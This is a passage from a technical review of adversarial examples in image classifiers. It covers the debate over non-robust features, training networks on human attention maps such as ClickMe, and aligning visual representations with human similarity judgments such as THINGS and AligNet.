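Ordinary training produced a much more robust network when only the images changed, so the data must play some part in the vulnerability. But the effect is weaker than it first looked. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used AutoAttack at 4/255 and measured only about 12 percent robust accuracy for a network trained on filtered images. At 8/255, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found 2.0 percent, compared with 61.6 percent after adversarial training.

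Crawford and colleagues also found a likely reason. When they used the newly trained network as a filter in turn, the pictures it produced looked like those from an ordinary network. The new network had apparently learned non-robust features too, even though its training images were meant to exclude them.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

The second experiment tests whether the patterns that attackers change really predict the label:

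1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Alter the image, by at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Relabel the altered image with the target class. A picture that people still see as a dog might now have the label "cat".
5. Train a fresh network on only these images and labels.
6. Test the fresh network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

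The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. Yet when Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets at random, the fresh network classified 63.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, the same method gave 87.9 percent, compared with about 11 percent for guessing.

There is a possible flaw in the random version. Pushing a dog picture towards "cat" may add a very faint trace of visible cat features, and a network could learn from thousands of such traces. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a simple linear classifier on features that were provably robust. It reached 23.5 percent on CIFAR-10, so some of the accuracy probably does come from robust features. (Goh compares this with a total of 88 percent, which seems to be the ImageNet figure.)

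A stricter version moves every label one place along the list of classes, so every dog is labelled "frog". The visible features of a dog now always go with the label "frog", so a network that learned them would call real dogs frogs. The fresh network still got 43.7 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images right, and gave the shifted label for only 16.2 percent. Goh's linear classifier scored 6.81 percent on this version, below chance, so leakage does not explain the result.

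When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to alter the images instead, the new network scored 5.8 percent on the correct labels and 65.5 percent on the shifted ones. The robust network's perturbations evidently contained little that could outweigh the visible features.

The results also help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted labels. Adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50 most often fooled ordinarily trained versions of the designs that learned most from those labels.

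### When a small change is large for the data

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case simple enough for exact mathematics. Two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common, and each image x comes from a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier is

sign(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ)

If the measurements vary independently, this rule weights each one by its class average divided by its variance. A measurement that barely differs between the classes can therefore get a large weight if it varies very little within each class.

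Suppose each image consists of two measurements. The first averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, and has a variance of 1. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1 and has a variance of 0.0025. Dividing the size of each mean by the variance gives weights of 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40. A typical image from the positive class, (1, 0.1), scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering the first measurement by 0.2 only reduces the score to 4.8, but lowering the second by 0.2 reduces it to −3 and changes the predicted class.

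A change of 0.2 in either measurement counts equally toward the attacker's budget, but it is a fifth of a standard deviation for the first measurement and four standard deviations for the second. This mismatch makes the second measurement a non-robust feature. The classifier is right on 98.7 percent of unaltered images but only 9 percent under the worst attacks of size 0.2. A classifier that uses only the first measurement is right on 84 percent of unaltered images and 79 percent under the worst attacks of that size.

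Robust training learns the correct averages but replaces Σ with

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the budget grows. (The formula holds for small budgets and a slightly simplified attacker.) The classifier then behaves as if every measurement varied more than it does, which matters most for those that vary least. With λ = 10, the weights in the example go from 1 and 40 to about 0.84 and 0.85, and accuracy is 86 percent on unaltered images and 79 percent under attack.

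Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon" because people decide what counts as a small change, and such a change can still alter patterns in the data that predict the label. Robustness does not always reduce accuracy. The researchers also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds a fragile one.

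### Adversarial examples with nothing to teach

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces their six comments and reports that two initially sceptical researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, reproduced the relabelling results.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) also showed that whether adversarial examples transfer between networks depends on how the attacker searches for them. Its attack pushes one network towards the target class while keeping ten similar networks on the correct answer. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the attack fooled the chosen network 98.6 percent of the time, about as often as ordinary projected gradient descent. But its examples fooled a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of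 the time, compared with 52.1 percent for the ordinary attack.

These examples also failed the relabelling test. After training on them with shifted labels, a fresh network scored 2.5 percent on the correct labels and 75.9 percent on the shifted ones. It had learned to match the shifted labels to what the pictures visibly showed. Perturbations of this kind exploit flaws in one network and contain almost nothing that predicts the label.

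Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns in the data. Each image is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with slight pixel noise, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 were enough to alter its predictions on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, so overfitting caused the weakness.

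Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), that some adversarial examples are bugs, but they argue that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. This seems right. Their evidence that non-robust features play more than a minor role is less convincing. Their network predicted the correct labels more often than the shifted ones, 43.7 to 16.2 percent, but in Nakkiran's replication with the ordinary attack at 8/255, the order was reversed, 23.7 to 40.4 percent. Which kind of feature a network relies on more therefore depends on the attack and the training setup.

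The formal definition of a useful non-robust feature is also too broad. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. The mixture meets the definition because it predicts the label and an attacker can reverse it, even though its fragile part predicts nothing. Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous, since every dataset has such features. But the shifted-label experiment does not rely on the definition. With Goh's mixtures, an attack would change only the useless part, and a new network trained on the attacked data would learn the wrong labels.

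Another commenter, Eric Wallace, showed that networks can also learn from other wrong labels, such as a model's own mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is the same process. If a model calls a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear on green backgrounds, a second network can learn the link between green and frogs from that mistake. This explanation is plausible, but the pattern in the example is one that people can see. Learning from wrong labels therefore shows that the labels contain information about useful patterns, but only the further controls show that people cannot see those patterns.

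### Other training objectives

Li and colleagues argue that a real feature should be useful under more than one kind of training. They used three methods that do not use labels to train new models on images filtered by an ordinary supervised network. These images should keep the network's non-robust features. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models remove added noise. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each model's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with the original images.

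On CIFAR-10, the lowest of these ratios across training methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 under supervised training but 0.074 under contrastive learning. Adversarial examples transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

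The experiments show that models trained in different ways rely on different fragile patterns, but not that these patterns fail to predict the label. Contrastive learning, for example, teaches a model to ignore heavy cropping and colour changes, so it may discard a faint pattern however predictive it is. The lowest CIFAR-10 ratio is also above the ratio that guessing would give, which is a little over 0.1. "Not real" here means "not useful to every kind of learner", which is a stricter standard than Ilyas and colleagues set.

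### Hidden parts of visible patterns

Some of these patterns may be part of things people can see. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish fragile patterns unrelated to anything people see from those that belong to something visible, such as the texture of a dog's nose. People use the whole nose, while a network may rely on a small, easily altered part of it.

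To test for the second kind, they trained networks on relabelled images, which should teach only non-robust features. They then tested the networks on images filtered by robust networks, which should contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, networks trained on randomly relabelled images should do no better than chance. They scored 21 to 23 percent on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10 percent. Training with shifted labels should push the score below chance, but those networks scored 11 to 14 percent on CIFAR-10 and 22 to 24 percent on nine groups of ImageNet animals, where chance is 11 percent.

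The CIFAR-10 margin is small, and the test assumes that the filtered images contain no separate non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues' work on filtered datasets makes this assumption doubtful, because non-robust features came back. They explain this by citing evidence of entanglement, including work by Springer and colleagues, which suggests that robust features are partly built from non-robust ones. If so, no filter can fully separate the two, and a network that relies on fragile patterns may often be using details of things people also see.

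### Telling real patterns from flaws

Crawford and colleagues also tried to sort individual adversarial examples. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points, reasoning that the copies should share patterns found in the data but not accidental flaws. Their score is

JS(f̃(x), f̃(x′)) / average JS for unaltered images of the two classes

Here f̃ is the average output of the four copies, x is the original image, and x′ is the altered one. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. A score near 1 means the copies' average output differs as much between x and x′ as between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 suggests a flaw in the attacked network alone.

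The table shows the share of successful CIFAR-10 attacks with a score below 0.1. SAM, or sharpness-aware minimisation, is a training method that favours parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly.

| Budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
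| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, standard attacks on an ordinary network almost always change something that its copies also respond to. SAM reduced the share of apparent flaws at small budgets but did not make the shared patterns harder to alter. Altering them took an average change of about 3/255 with or without SAM, compared with 13/255 after adversarial training.

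A second test supports the distinction. Crawford and colleagues took altered images and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1 percent of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9 percent of the time, and 85.7 percent returned to the correct label.

The score is less reliable for single images. If an image lies close to a class border, a slight change to a real pattern may fool the attacked network while barely affecting the copies, which would look like a flaw. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes how copies could also share flaws. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition, and an attacker can exploit the resulting interference.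 Experiments on toy models and vision transformers suggest that the data shape the overlaps, so networks trained on the same data could share weak points that don't help predict the label. The experiments show that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

Transfer between networks is therefore weaker evidence of a real pattern than the shifted-label test, in which a new network must classify unmodified photographs correctly. Perturbations that pass this test are the best examples of models detecting patterns that people cannot see. Perturbations are just errors if they fool only one network and stop working after a slight crop, or if they appear only after a network has memorised wrong labels.

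Even a real pattern may be reliable only for images like those in the training set. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five medical datasets. Accuracy on tissue slides reached 59.24 percent, where chance is 11 percent, but the targets were random, so leakage may account for part of this result. Adversarial training, which discourages the use of such patterns, lowered accuracy on ordinary slides from 88.55 to 76.08 percent but raised it from 24.89 to 45.78 percent on slides damaged by noise, blur and the like.

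Fragile patterns may also mislead models when nobody has altered the image. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, found that ordinary networks misclassified 4 to 5 percent of ImageNet test photographs that adversarially trained networks got right, while adversarially trained networks misclassified 8 to 12 percent that ordinary networks got right. When fine detail was removed from the first group of photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 31.8 percent of them correctly. Some of this is expected by chance, since any two networks disagree on some images and almost any disturbance will correct some errors.

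A faint pattern may be good evidence of a cat in untouched photographs, but a picture of a dog still shows a dog after an attacker adds that pattern to it. A model that labels the altered picture a cat is therefore wrong, whether or not models ought to use such patterns.

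## Training vision models on human attention maps

A network that recognised objects from the parts people use might rely less on patterns people cannot see. One way to encourage this is to ask people which parts of a picture matter and train the network to depend on those parts.

### Collecting the maps

Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, collected such judgments with an online game called ClickMe. A player sees an ImageNet photograph with its category written above it and paints over the parts most informative for recognising it. A neural network then classifies the object from the painted parts alone. The round ends when the right category is among the network's top five predictions, or after seven seconds, and faster rounds earn more points. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs, about 2.4 each. They mostly painted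 the faces of animals and parts such as wheels, engines and cockpits.

The ClickMe maps correlated strongly with those from an earlier version of the game in which both players were people, which suggests that players with a network as their partner did not simply learn to paint what networks recognise. Linsley and colleagues also flashed partly hidden pictures at 120 people, who had about half a second to say whether each showed an animal. People reached their best accuracy with only 6 percent of the pixels showing when the visible parts were chosen using ClickMe maps, but needed the whole picture when they were chosen using maps of where people look without any task.

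The maps therefore show which regions are enough for people to recognise an object, but not which properties of those regions people use. A network that relied on a faint pattern in the fur on a dog's face could match the human map perfectly and still be easy to fool.

### The neural harmonizer

To compare a network with these maps, researchers need a map of what the network uses. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) used the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels, which shows how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the output. They scored agreement as the rank correlation between this map and the human one, divided by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players.

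Among 84 networks, the best agreement with the human maps was 38 percent. Only 42 networks beat a baseline, the average of all ClickMe maps, which is roughly a blob in the middle of the frame. Among the newer and more accurate networks, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8 percent, reached only 22 percent agreement.

Their remedy, the neural harmonizer, trains a network to classify images and match the human maps at the same time. It minimises

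λ₁ Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺ ‖₂ + L(θ, x, y) + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

Here g is the network's gradient map and φ is the human map. The second term is the usual classification loss, and the third discourages large parameters. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the first and third terms. For photographs without a human map, the researchers left out the first term, which works as follows:

1. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks both maps. The loss compares them at full size and at several smaller sizes, because players paint too roughly for a pixel-by-pixel match.
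2. z standardises each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. The superscript + replaces negative values with 0, so only regions of above-average importance count.
4. The double bars measure the remaining distance between the maps.

Suppose a picture has four regions (face, body, grass and sky), and the network's gradient map is (7, 3, 1, 1). Standardising gives (1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82), and replacing the negative values with zero leaves (1.63, 0, 0, 0). The same steps turn a human map of (8, 4, 0, 0) into (1.51, 0.30, 0, 0), which is about 0.33 away. If the network were 100 times as sensitive everywhere, its map would be (700, 300, 100, 100), and the distance would still be 0.33. Ignoring scale in this way makes training easier, but it also means that the first term doesn't limit the network's sensitivity.

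The harmonizer raised a vision transformer's agreement with people from 28.7 to 72.6 percent, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4 percent. Two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, also improved on both measures. A third, EfficientNetB0, agreed with people much more than before but gained little accuracy.

### Two maps of the same network

A transformer's attention weights, which determine how much each image patch draws on the others, provide a second way to see which parts of an image it uses. Fel and colleagues used attention rollout, which combines these weights across layers into a single map. The correlation between these maps and the ClickMe maps was 0.393 for the ordinary transformer and 0.38 for the harmonized one.

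Internal attention therefore barely changed and, if anything, became slightly less like human attention. Fel and colleagues infer that the harmonizer changes how the network turns information into a decision, not where it attends. The result also shows that where a network appears to look depends on how this is measured, so a close match to human attention on one map is weak evidence that the network sees as people do.

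This evidence is even weaker when the network was trained to match human maps. *Divisive Decisions* (2025), which also studies training on human maps, cites earlier work in which networks learned to produce convincing but misleading maps without losing accuracy.

Behaviour is a better test of these models than how closely their attention maps match people's. Fel and colleagues asked 199 people to sort partly revealed photographs into animals and non-animals, and gave networks the same task. As more of the important pixels became visible, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, although the training had not targeted this. The training therefore probably changed more than the model's attention maps, but the test involved no adversarial attacks.

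### Attacking harmonized networks

Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, attacked models trained on human attention maps as part of a study of 283 networks. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they looked for the smallest perturbation that changed each network's answer. They then measured the perturbation's size in the ℓ2 norm and its rank correlation with the ClickMe map. The correlation is high when the perturbation falls mainly on parts that people find important.

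More accurate networks needed larger perturbations (correlation 0.70), but those perturbations fell less on the parts of the image people use (correlation −0.53). For the most accurate network, at 89.57 percent, the match between perturbations and human attention maps was −0.15, which means the attack mostly changed the background. The match was 0.38 for MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 78.98 percent accuracy.

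Harmonized networks did fairly well on both measures. A harmonized ResNet-50 tolerated perturbations of 14.69 on average, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one. The harmonized version was 14 percent more accurate on ordinary photographs. Attacks on harmonized networks matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network tested. Linsley and colleagues argue that attacks that match these maps are less dangerous because people are more likely to notice them or be affected in the same way.

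This may not be robustness in the usual sense. Every attack succeeded, on every network and photograph, so the study compares how much an attacker has to change a photograph, not whether the network withstands an attack. The distances are also hard to relate to standard budgets. The search allowed a radius of at most 10, but the reported average distances are larger, so the two figures must use different units.

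The attack was weak because it took only three gradient steps at each perturbation size, with a binary search to find the smallest size that worked. It therefore probably overstates how much the networks tolerate, perhaps more for harmonized ones, because harmonizing reshapes the gradients that the attack follows. Linsley and colleagues repeated part of the study with a slower, stronger attack on 100 networks and 100 photographs. The networks ranked similarly in tolerance under both attacks (correlation 0.71), but the researchers gave no separate result for harmonized networks.

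The improved match with human maps also follows partly from the training itself. The harmonizer trains the network's gradients to resemble the human maps, and an ℓ2 attack starts by moving along the gradient. An attack of only three steps has little opportunity to change direction.

A perturbation on a monkey's face is still an adversarial example if people still see a monkey. The correlation measures where the pixels change, not whether the face looks like something else afterward, and Linsley and colleagues did not test the attacked pictures on people. Even an obvious change can fool a network without fooling people. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people stayed above 93 percent accuracy on pictures covered with geometric masks, while several models' performance dropped sharply at the easiest level.

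### Where a gradient falls and how large it is

Stronger attacks also weaken the claim that scale was making networks robust. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) tested ImageNet networks with AutoAttack. Perturbations of 4/255 reduced accuracy from 76.35 percent to zero for an ordinary ResNet-50 and from 86.13 percent to zero for an ordinary Swin-L transformer. A smaller Swin transformer fell to zero accuracy even at 1/255.

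People almost never notice a change that small. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. The participants missed nearly all the changes of 1/255 but spotted more than 80 percent of those at 8/255. More accurate networks may need somewhat larger perturbations, but the perturbations can still be invisible, at least for these transformers.

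Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured the quantity that the harmonizer's standardisation discards. For a small budget ε on each pixel value, the most an attacker can raise the loss L is approximately

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of δᵀ∇L = ε ‖∇L‖₁

The right-hand side is the budget times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If the gradient for two pixels is (3, −1) and the budget is 0.1, the best attack is (0.1, −0.1), which raises the loss by 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The sum of absolute values averaged 3,013 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 57 for an adversarially trained one, which had 34.96 percent robust accuracy.

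A Swin transformer trained to keep this sum small, using only unaltered photographs, reached 51.58 percent robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 56.12 percent for adversarial training. Much of the benefit of adversarial training can therefore come from making gradients smaller, without any information about what people look at.

The location of the gradient seems to matter too. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues improved robustness by training networks to concentrate their gradients on the edges in a picture, without directly penalising the gradients' size. Ganz, Kawar and Elad had earlier made networks more robust by training their gradients to look meaningful to people (*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, 2022). *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports gains of 2 to 4 percent from training on boxes and outlines around objects.

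These results make it plausible that harmonizing helps a little, but they don't show that the benefit comes from human judgment. A computer can find edges without human input, and the 2020 study also found significant gains from maps produced by an adversarially trained network. Robustness may also make a network's explanations more human-like. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) links human-like explanations to networks whose design limits how fast their output can change as the input changes, which makes them robust without any human maps.

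### Using human maps inside adversarial training

Some researchers have used human maps to decide which pixels the attacker may change during training. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, did this with recordings of where bird experts look when they identify a species. They alter each training image by

δ = 2ε Ã ⊙ ∇L, where Ã = ½ max(A) − A

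Here A is the gaze map, ε sets the strength, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Suppose the experts' attention is 1 on the bird's head and 0 on the sky. The weights Ã are then −0.5 on the head and 0.5 on the sky. In the sky, the change raises the loss, as in ordinary adversarial training, so the network learns to ignore the sky. On the head, the change lowers the loss, which makes the picture easier to classify and encourages the network to depend on the head.

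At the strongest setting, the overlap between the top 5 percent of pixels in the network's map and those in the experts' map rose from 33.42 to 50.62 percent, while accuracy fell from 67.58 to 64.99 percent. The main results for this network do not include accuracy under attack. There is little reason to expect protection on the bird's head, where a real attacker would push in the opposite direction from the training.

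Redgrave and Czajka tested a similar idea with AutoAttack. During training, their method attacks only the pixels outside the human-marked region, so that the network can keep using fragile but informative details of the object. In testing, the attacker may change every pixel. The human maps here outline the whole bird rather than record attention. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50 that distinguishes 200 bird species.

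| Training | Unaltered | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.72% | 0.15% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Standard adversarial training | 34.63% | 27.79% | 13.37% | 4.59% |
| Attack spares the bird, as outlined by people | 52.28% | 42.65% | 19.55% | 5.04% |
| Attack spares pixels chosen by a network | 57.21% | 43.97% | 13.67% | 1.64% |
| Attack is weaker outside important regions | 46.68% | 38.00% | 17.54% | 4.19% |
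| Attack uses the mildest changes that fool the network | 53.19% | 43.95% | 20.89% | 5.60% |

Human outlines did much better than network-chosen pixels at the two larger budgets. One possible reason is that the network also marked surroundings, such as a hummingbird feeder, which then went unprotected. But the last method, friendly adversarial training, uses no human data and beat the human outlines in every column, and did so again on a second network design.

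The method in the fifth row does roughly the opposite of sparing the bird. It concentrates the attack on the regions that are important to the network's output, yet it too beat standard adversarial training at all but the largest budget. These methods all use a milder attack during training, which may explain much of the gain.

### Recent work with gaze data

ClickMe is still used to measure human likeness, for example in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). Newer training methods often replace its maps with other sources. *Learning to Look* (2025) uses maps generated by a vision-language model, which are easier to obtain than human maps but resemble human attention only as closely as the model allows. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trains robot controllers on predicted human gaze and finds that their advantage grows when the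 camera image is degraded by lighting changes or sensor noise, though these are not targeted attacks.

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, adjusted only the attention weights of a vision transformer to match maps of where people look in photographs. As a control, which most of this work lacks, Knights trained a second copy on the same maps assigned to the wrong photographs. The correctly trained copy matched human attention better on all five measures. People gave living things 0.077 more attention than objects. This difference was 0.021 for the original transformer, 0.025 for the copy trained on mismatched maps and 0.029 for the correctly trained copy, so about half of the small gain also occurred with mismatched maps.

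Making the transformer's attention more human-like did not change its accuracy on ordinary photographs, damaged ones or unusual views of objects, so it did not make the transformer more robust to damage. A similar procedure on a ResNet-50 made its attention less human-like and reduced its accuracy from 80.3 to 68.7 percent. Knights did not run adversarial attacks. Running AutoAttack on networks harmonized with correct and with shuffled ClickMe maps would show whether the human content of the maps makes a network harder to fool.

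## Training vision models on similarity judgments and brain recordings

Attention maps show which parts of a picture people use, but not which pictures they see as similar. Most people would sooner group a lizard with a horse than with a fern, even if the lizard's colour and texture are closer to the fern's. Researchers have trained networks on such similarity judgments, and on brain recordings, to test whether networks that organise pictures more as people do are also harder to fool.

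### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The largest collection of answers, THINGS, covers 1,854 kinds of object. People often disagree about triplets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, so no model can match every answer. The best possible score is about 67 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, worked out a network's choice from its embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes for each picture near its last layer. They measured the similarity of each pair by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

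S_ij = x_i · x_j / (‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖)

The picture outside the most similar pair is the network's odd one out. A second formula turns the similarities into the probability that a and b are the closest pair among i, j and k:

p(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

Suppose each of a network's embeddings has two numbers, one for leafy texture and one for signs of an animal. A lizard is (3, 1), a fern is (3, 0) and a horse is (0, 1). The lizard and the fern are the closest pair, so the network picks the horse as the odd one out, while people pick the fern.

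Muttenthaler and colleagues also learned a linear map W that replaces each embedding x with Wx. They fitted W to make the human choices as probable as possible. In the example, W might multiply the texture number by 0.2 and the animal number by 2. Similarity is then the dot product of the mapped embeddings, (Wx_i) · (Wx_j), without dividing by their lengths.

| Pair | Similarity before | Probability | Similarity after | Probability |
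|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and fern | 0.95 | 52.1% | 0.36 | 2.5% |
| Lizard and horse | 0.32 | 27.7% | 4 | 95.7% |
| Horse and fern | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 1.8% |

The network now picks the fern. It had the necessary information all along but gave texture too much weight.

### Larger networks are not reliably closer to people

Larger and more accurate ImageNet networks did not consistently match human judgments better. Across the networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested in 2022, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of only 0.099 with accuracy at predicting people's odd-one-out choices. The training objective and data mattered much more than the network's size or design.

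A learned linear map helped substantially, including on two other collections of judgments in which people arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. With the map, networks trained on captioned pictures or on very large labelled collections reached 60 to 61.5 percent on THINGS. Scores were about the same for captioned collections ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so more data alone seems unlikely to close the remaining gap.

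*The challenge of representation learning* (Günther, Marelli and Petilli, 2023) found a similar pattern with ratings and response times. Of the 26 networks it compared, GoogLeNet, published in 2015, predicted people's behaviour best overall. The paper speculates that the cause is the usual way of scoring classifiers, which treats mistaking a spotted salamander for a European fire salamander as just as wrong as mistaking it for a toaster.

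A linear map can improve the match with human judgments without making a network any harder to fool. Two pictures with identical embeddings still have identical embeddings after the map, so the map cannot remove any of the network's exact metamers at that stage. It could reduce oversensitivity by shrinking the directions an attacker exploits, but it learns only from unaltered pictures, which don't reveal those directions. In the example, the map doubles the animal number, so a faint speckle that raises this number for the fern would have twice the effect.

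### Human-like models and difficult photographs

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, give a theoretical reason why agreement with people should help a model learn. Alice sees a new object and tells Bob, for pairs of familiar objects, which of the two it is closer to. Bob interprets her answers using his own sense of similarity. If the two disagree on a share ε of such comparisons, each answer gives Bob at most this many bits of information:

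C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

When ε is 0.1, an answer gives Bob about 0.53 bits of information. At 0.5 it gives him none, and at 0.9 it gives him 0.53 bits again, because he can reverse everything Alice says. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape, in which models with very high or very low agreement with people learn new categories from fewer examples than models in between.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments and found such a U-shape. But they centred it on the average model's agreement with humans, which may not be 50 percent, where the theory puts the low point.

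They also found that more human-like models did better on ImageNet-A, even after correcting for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-A is a collection of photographs that most ImageNet models misclassify. Researchers often call these photographs "natural adversarial examples", but nobody has altered them, so they are not adversarial examples in the sense used here.

This result is a correlation, and a training method could improve both scores without one causing the other. The theory also has little bearing on deliberate attacks, because ε is an average over random comparisons and an attacker needs only one input that works. Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that the theory extends to these attacks, since an attacker looks for inputs on which the model and people disagree. But a model could agree with people on 99.9 percent of comparisons and still have an adversarial example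 close to every photograph.

### AligNet

To find out what human judgments contribute, researchers have to train on them. THINGS has millions of answers but few pictures, and networks trained directly on it overfit. In almost every case they then became worse at learning new categories from one example. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, avoided this problem by training one network to imitate people and using it to generate judgments about many more pictures. Their method, AligNet, has five steps:

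1. Take SigLIP-So400m, a large network trained on captioned images, as the teacher. Fit a linear map to its embeddings using 4.7 million human answers from THINGS. The fit uses estimated probabilities for each answer, so the teacher also learns where people are unsure. Its accuracy rises from 44.24 to 61.7 percent, against a ceiling of 66.67 percent.
2. Run the ImageNet training images through the teacher and group them into clusters of similar embeddings.
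3. Make ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another.
4. Use the teacher to calculate, for each triplet, the probability that each pair is the closest.
5. Train other networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities.

The students minimise

(1/B) Σ KL(σ(S′/τ′) ‖ σ(S†/τ†)) + λ‖θ* − θ†‖²

Here S′ and S† are the teacher's and student's three similarities for a triplet, and B is the number of triplets. The function σ is the exponential formula from the odd-one-out task, and τ′ and τ† control how sharply it favours the closest pair. KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The last term keeps the student's parameters θ† close to their original values θ*, so that the new training does not erase what the student learned earlier.

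The students' gains could come from the human judgments or from copying a stronger network. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore trained a second set of students the same way but without the map fitted to human answers. The table shows odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS for three students of the same size.

| Student's original training | Original | Copied the teacher, no human answers | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
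| ImageNet labels (ViT-B) | 34.92% | 47.47% | 60.45% |
| Images alone (DINOv2) | 51.24% | 49.49% | 62.13% |
| Captioned images (SigLIP) | 43.20% | 46.44% | 62.54% |

Human answers made the AligNet students more human-like. On new triplets drawn from three broadly different categories, the students matched the majority's choice 65.7 to 68.6 percent of the time, while individual people matched it 61.92 percent.

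The students also improved at ordinary vision tasks. With one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Every network also did better when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images, for example when it learned "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then had to recognise poodles. Every network in the main comparison improved on ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

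Human judgments account for only part of these gains. In the one-example test, students that copied the teacher without human answers kept most of the improvement, and adding the human answers produced a small but statistically significant further gain. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not run this comparison on ImageNet-A, so it is unknown how much of the 9.5-point gain there came from human judgments.

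### Hard photographs are not attacks

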